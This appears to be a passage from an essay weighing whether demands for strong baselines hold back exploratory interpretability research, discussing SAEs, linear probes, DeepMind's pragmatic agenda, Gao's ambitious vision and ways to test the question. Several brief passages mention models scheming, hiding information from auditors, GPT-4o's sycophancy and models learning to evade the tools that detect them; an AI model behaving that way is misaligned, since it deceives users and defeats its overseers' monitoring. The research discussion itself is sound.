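In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving SAEs' reconstruction scores. Once the team began testing SAEs on practical tasks, he says, it learned fairly quickly where they were useful and where simple methods beat them. The change of approach probably helped, since reconstruction scores don't measure how SAEs compare with simple methods on practical tasks. But the team also had better SAEs and more experience by then.

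A reader of *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* quotes Nanda's remark that his MATS scholars from six months earlier were strikingly better than those from a year earlier. His teaching could be the reason, but stronger applicants or better AI tools would have had the same effect.

The best evidence supports the narrower claim that simple methods are often enough, as they were in AxBench, in AuditBench and on the 113 classification tasks. For a task with a known concept, a simple method's chance of working is well above 5%, so it is worth spending a few days on one.

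There is much less evidence for the advice to abandon a project after two weeks. Researchers can count the months they wasted on projects that failed, but they rarely find out how the projects they dropped would have turned out.

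## Does requiring strong baselines hold back exploratory interpretability research?

A new method usually performs worst when it first appears, because its inventors haven't found good settings for it, its code is full of bugs, and nobody knows which tasks suit it. The linear probe it is compared with has had decades of use. If researchers drop every idea that loses its first comparison, they will drop some that would have won a few years later.

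Suppose a simple baseline scores 80 on some task, and two new methods both start at 70 and gain a point a month. One keeps improving until it reaches 90, and the other levels off at 78. A funder who checks after six months will find both at 76, four points behind the baseline. The funder could keep both to avoid losing the better method, but would then waste money on the other. Tuning the baseline more carefully wouldn't help the funder choose between them, because their scores at six months are the same.

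This is a good objection to one kind of rule, but people who argue about baselines tend to confuse three different rules. The hypothetical detector of harmful requests, which scored 93% against 94% for a tuned linear probe, shows how much the rules differ.

| Rule | What happens to the detector |
|---|---|
| Report the baseline | The team publishes both scores |
| Beat the baseline | The team publishes both scores, but can't call the detector better until it wins |
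| Beat the baseline before publication or funding | The team can't publish, and may lose its grant |

Only the last rule would have blocked publication of the method that was going to reach 90. Under the other two, its inventors could have published it, reported that it did worse than the baseline, and kept working on it.

Requiring a new method to beat its baseline also undermines the requirement that the baseline be strong, because it gives researchers a reason to leave the baseline untuned. A conference that wants well-tuned baselines therefore has to accept some papers whose methods lose to them, as TMLR's criteria allow.

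### The precedent of neural networks

People who want more patience with new methods often point to deep learning. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts lists neural networks, and number theory before modern encryption, among the fields that people once dismissed as obscure and irrelevant. He has seen several parts of AI go from unfashionable to dominant, so he prefers to judge individual claims rather than dismiss a whole area, which might steer people away from something important.

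The history of image recognition partly supports the view that requiring strong baselines holds back exploratory research. Systems built on hand-designed image features won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and its basic design dated from the 1980s. A funder who required neural networks to beat other methods at recognising photographs would have stopped this work long before it succeeded. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had supported a small group of neural network researchers since 2004 without requiring this.

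But neural networks were already succeeding at some tasks. Banks were using them to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, and by 2011 they had won a contest in recognising traffic signs. Sceptics believed the big win when it came because it was on a shared test against strong competitors. The example is a good argument against requiring a method to win before funding it, but not against comparing it with strong baselines.

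Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, doubt that the precedent carries over at all. Deep learning got ahead of its theory, they write, but its accuracy rose on benchmarks that people accepted. Research on explaining AI models has no such clear signal of progress, so they expect that inventing more methods will mostly add to the confusion. (They aim this at methods that are supposed to help users, and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.)

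We also can't use a list of neglected ideas that later succeeded to judge how often patience is worthwhile, because nobody keeps a matching list of those that deserved neglect.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that critics should go easy on young research programmes, because a programme can take decades to become progressive. He called a programme progressive if it predicts new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if its supporters only patch it after each failure. But he also expected supporters to admit how badly their programme was doing, and thought that journals and funders could reasonably turn away people who stuck with a degenerating one.

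Lakatos's standard would have allowed almost anyone to work on SAEs in 2023, as long as they honestly reported the linear probe's results alongside their own. But he set no time limit, and his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend complained that without one, nobody can use the standard to decide when to stop, which is the same problem the funder had at six months.

### Payoffs that nobody can foresee

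Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects to something broader than baselines: Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision, which calls for research that pays off within about ten years. In a comment on it, he writes that major scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity. He thinks it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the biggest breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

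Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches, so anyone who thinks these can succeed should lean towards them. Ngo then withdrew the word because it had lumped together work meant mainly to influence politics and engineering-style work on making models safer, both of which he distrusts. He wants more of a third kind of work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. Shah pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes a lot of what most people would call science.

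Both could be right, since Shah is talking about most progress and Ngo about the rare largest advances. The practical question is then how to divide people and money. Google DeepMind agrees that some of the field should do undirected basic science, but says its own team disagrees about how much. It thinks researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it, which is plausible, but it gives no numbers to support the claim.

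Ngo objects to choosing projects by their foreseeable payoff, which a funder does when it demands early success on a safety task. This argument has little to do with baselines, and he could accept a linear probe baseline in every paper.

The interpretability researcher David Bau also defends curiosity, using the story of Galileo's telescope (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). Galileo improved the newly invented spyglass from threefold to about twentyfold magnification and showed the senators of Venice distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and found the moons of Jupiter.

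A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, because he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added a passage about whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Curiosity guided by a question is much closer to what DeepMind recommends, although Galileo's question served no practical goal. The story also includes a baseline, since the senators could compare the spyglass with their own eyes, and nobody had found Jupiter's moons by eye.

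### Full understanding as a goal

A few days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), a personal defence of the goal DeepMind had given up, understanding neural networks completely. Gao gives two reasons for pursuing it. First, behaviour alone may not distinguish between the hypotheses we care about, such as whether a model is scheming. Second, future AI will probably look very different from today's, and a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works. Gao compares the alternative to fixing broken software by flipping settings until it runs.

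Gao still wants the ambitious approach to be measured, and thinks there are surprisingly good tests for it. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use it to predict when the feature should be active, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and see whether the model still performs as well. To test a circuit, they can interfere with everything outside it. The strongest tests Gao can think of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and work up to the stronger ones.

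The main evidence of progress is that circuits have become smaller. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their explanation used more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left out a whole class of components. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

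The newer circuits also pass a somewhat harder test. The team switches off the rest of the model by replacing each component with its average over all kinds of text, which is harder because an average over examples of the task alone can keep some information about the task in the model. But the comparison is loose, as Gao acknowledges, because the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model.

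Here Gao and Google DeepMind do disagree. Gao hopes to make a model like GPT-1 fully interpretable, learn from it, and then move on to GPT-2. Google DeepMind considers models of that size too artificial for open-ended exploration and wants a more convincing link to safety before it will support such a project. It also wants to judge ambitious work by how much it helps on tasks. If researchers had to beat a probe at monitoring a current chatbot, Gao's approach would fail immediately because it can't yet be run on such a model.

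Exploratory papers could still report baselines that fit the work, such as randomly chosen circuits or circuits found with an older method. They can't treat their own measures as a substitute for usefulness, as happened with SAEs and reconstruction. Gao's tests are stricter, but they are also measures from within interpretability.

Some readers doubted the goal of full understanding. One commenter argued that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. If "full understanding" only means well-supported answers to particular questions, the commenter couldn't see how it differs from pragmatic interpretability. Another commenter defended the goal, arguing that pragmatic tools are limited because using them to correct models gives the models an incentive to hide what the tools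 detect.

Gao acknowledges that ambitious interpretability research has an incentive problem. A circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than earlier ones, so researchers have little incentive to write a paper about it. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more, which would also help authors who tune their baselines.

### When the score misleads

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. DeepMind accepts that this applies to its proxy tasks, and advises teams to keep asking how they could do well on a task without getting closer to the goal, and to test on different data. This helps with failures the team can imagine, and a second proxy task chosen by somebody else might catch some of the others.

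A commenter on DeepMind's post described how a simple baseline could mislead researchers. Writing the first words of a model's answer for it is an easy way to elicit information the model is hiding, and it was one of the best tools in AuditBench. The commenter suspects that it works because current models don't guard against this technique. More capable models probably will, and a method that reads activations could then outperform it. Researchers could test this now by teaching a model about the technique and rerunning the comparison.

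This is a strong objection to requiring that a method beat the baselines on today's models before publication, since that rule could block a method that people will need later. But it doesn't justify leaving out the comparison. Researchers who expect the ranking to reverse on another kind of model can report results for both kinds.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic doubt that a young field knows what to measure. They start from Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that share the same average, spread and correlation but look nothing alike when plotted. In their own work, a change to how they trained SAEs looked promising on summary scores until they inspected the features and saw that the scores were misleading.

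They also argue that a single number is more useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses than for finding new ones. A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain why the Sun shines would have missed nuclear physics, however careful the measurements. In a young science, they put more trust in a pattern too detailed to be noise or an instrument fault, such as the first cells seen under a microscope. Such a finding counts even if the observer looked at hundreds of uninteresting things first.

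Researchers can't report a baseline's score where no sensible score exists, so this argument applies even to the mildest of the three rules. But it doesn't remove the need for controls. Olah and Jermyn themselves won't accept a saliency map because of its striking structure, since that structure might come from the image rather than the network.

Researchers can also misinterpret a striking pattern that is real. In 2019, Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and the example helped persuade much of the field. Cammarata now believes they misread it, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. He also says it was the only such circuit they saw.

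Another complaint is that researchers end up pursuing scores instead of understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for whether a chosen number improves. Working with a model's internals is harder, but researchers who do it still have to compete with methods that don't use the internals. The best-scoring research survives, though it may not have taught anyone anything.

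The post's example is the method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that turns activations into sentences. They acknowledge that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and that the describing model may add things that aren't there. yogesh concludes that the method is likely to fail in the long run, both at being practically useful and at providing understanding. The complaint is fair about understanding but seems too harsh about practical use, because AI agents equipped with the method beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark, and the team confirmed its main case studies with independent methods.

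DeepMind would answer that only new methods need full comparisons, so requiring strong baselines would not hold back work that explains a phenomenon, as long as reviewers apply that distinction. They might not, because a score is much easier to read than an explanation. Nanda would add that an insight can be true but not useful.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay from later the same month, argues that each camp is right about something important but also misses something. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data.

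### Does the field judge itself too harshly?

Potts is concerned about how interpretability researchers react when a method loses to a baseline. He thinks they agonise over their methods and minor setbacks more than people in any other part of AI. He contrasts them with researchers in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a language model into a useful assistant. When reports suggested that some supposed breakthroughs in post-training came from contaminated data, researchers there carried on and made progress rather than declaring their field in crisis.

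SAEs were treated differently. According to Potts, most criticism of them had little effect until influential insiders joined in. Opinion then turned abruptly, he says, as if being bad at some tasks made SAEs bad at all of them. Potts thinks this reaction went too far, even though he helped build AxBench, one of the benchmarks on which SAEs did badly.

This objection does apply to merely reporting baselines, since publishing one bad result can be enough to set off the reaction. But reporting fewer baselines would be an odd remedy. Enthusiasm for SAEs fell so far partly because it had risen so high without any comparisons. If somebody had published a careful test against linear probes in 2023, it would probably not have risen as high.

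Potts also thinks benchmark scores can help unusual ideas. Without a shared test, famous groups get attention whatever they do, while an unknown researcher with a strange new method has to justify every assumption. If the method does well on a benchmark, people are likely to listen.

### Evidence in both directions

Some exploratory work on neural networks has led to better models. Potts cites a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to, then used it to find a better classifier than any before it. Research on induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a different family of models. Zeiler and Fergus explored first and compared their classifier with existing ones afterwards, which is the order DeepMind recommends for curiosity-driven projects.

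He found no equally good example in safety when he wrote in August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic, but people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no study of its internals contributed. Interpretability has since played a part in audits of Claude models before release, so his observation is less true now.

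Individual neurons are the best example of a research direction that was dropped and later revived. In 2023, Anthropic rated how interpretable a small model's neurons were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Most of the field moved to SAEs before interest in neurons revived in 2026.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this revival will last. But if this is another case of researchers giving up on a method too early, they gave up on the simple method of studying single neurons. Routinely reporting single-neuron results next to those for every SAE would have kept attention on the old approach and shown sooner whether it was catching up in newer models.

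Losing to a baseline also doesn't always discourage researchers. Subhash Kantamneni co-led the study in which SAEs failed to help on 113 classification tasks. A year later, he was one of three people who led work on the method that turns activations into sentences, which is at least as elaborate as an SAE. Agents using it could uncover a model's hidden behaviour even without access to the training data, which had made semantic search a strong baseline in the earlier hidden-goal game. This is only one researcher's case, but a run of losses to baselines led to a better method.

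The harm from skipping baselines is easier to document. Google DeepMind says it learned little from its early months of work on SAEs, which were expensive to train. Producing the original Gemma Scope collection took more than a fifth as much computing as training GPT-3, and would cost very roughly $200,000 to $350,000 at cloud prices. Fitting linear probes to the same activations would have added almost nothing to that cost.

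There is also little sign that the field's problem was a lack of new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explaining AI models from the three big machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. They also don't separate original methods from safe, minor variations on old ones.

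Studies of other sciences offer some support for each side. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives people years to work, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The Hughes scientists produced far more high-impact papers but also more flops, and they moved into new topics more often. This supports Ngo's side on funding, although the institute chose its scientists for their promise, which no comparison group can fully match.

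The other study concerns registered reports, which some journals accept after reviewing a study's plan, before anyone knows the result. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to rate such papers alongside ordinary ones from psychology and neuroscience. The raters found the registered reports clearly more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. So a demanding standard needn't make published work less novel or creative, at least when acceptance doesn't depend on the result. But open-ended exploration rarely fits a plan written in advance, and the study can't show which projects people never proposed.

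### How someone could measure the effect

None of the essays in this debate cites a study of whether baseline requirements discourage exploration in interpretability. A funder could run one by randomly assigning grant holders to three groups. The first would only have to report a tuned baseline, the second would have to beat one to get their funding renewed, and the third would have no baseline requirement. After several years, judges who didn't know which group the work came from would assess it. They would have to consider abandoned projects too, because critics fear that baseline requirements keep some work from ever appearing.

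Breakthroughs are so rare that a study would need many grants to detect a rule's effect on them. Suppose one exploratory grant in ten leads to something important, and a strict rule lowers that to one in twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the study would need about 430 grants under each rule, which is probably more than interpretability can supply. A smaller study could test whether applicants propose less unusual projects when they know the strict rule applies.

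An easier option is to classify papers from 2026 in the same way as the 617 earlier ones, most of which came before the strongest demands for baselines, and to record whether each paper explores a phenomenon without a fixed task. A fall in exploratory papers would be only weak evidence that these demands were the cause, because fields also change for other reasons. Lindsey, for example, attributes the recent shift at Anthropic to the urgency of present-day safety work, not to methods losing to baselines.

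Experiments with AI agents could provide data on part of this question. Some agents would have to drop any idea that was behind the baseline after a few hours, while others could persist. Comparing the two groups would show how often the early cutoff discards methods that would later have beaten the baseline. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic reported for its automated researchers, running 430 projects of 20 hours each would cost about $190,000 per rule. The comparison wouldn't show whether PhD students avoid risky ideas because they worry about their careers, since agents don't have careers to protect.
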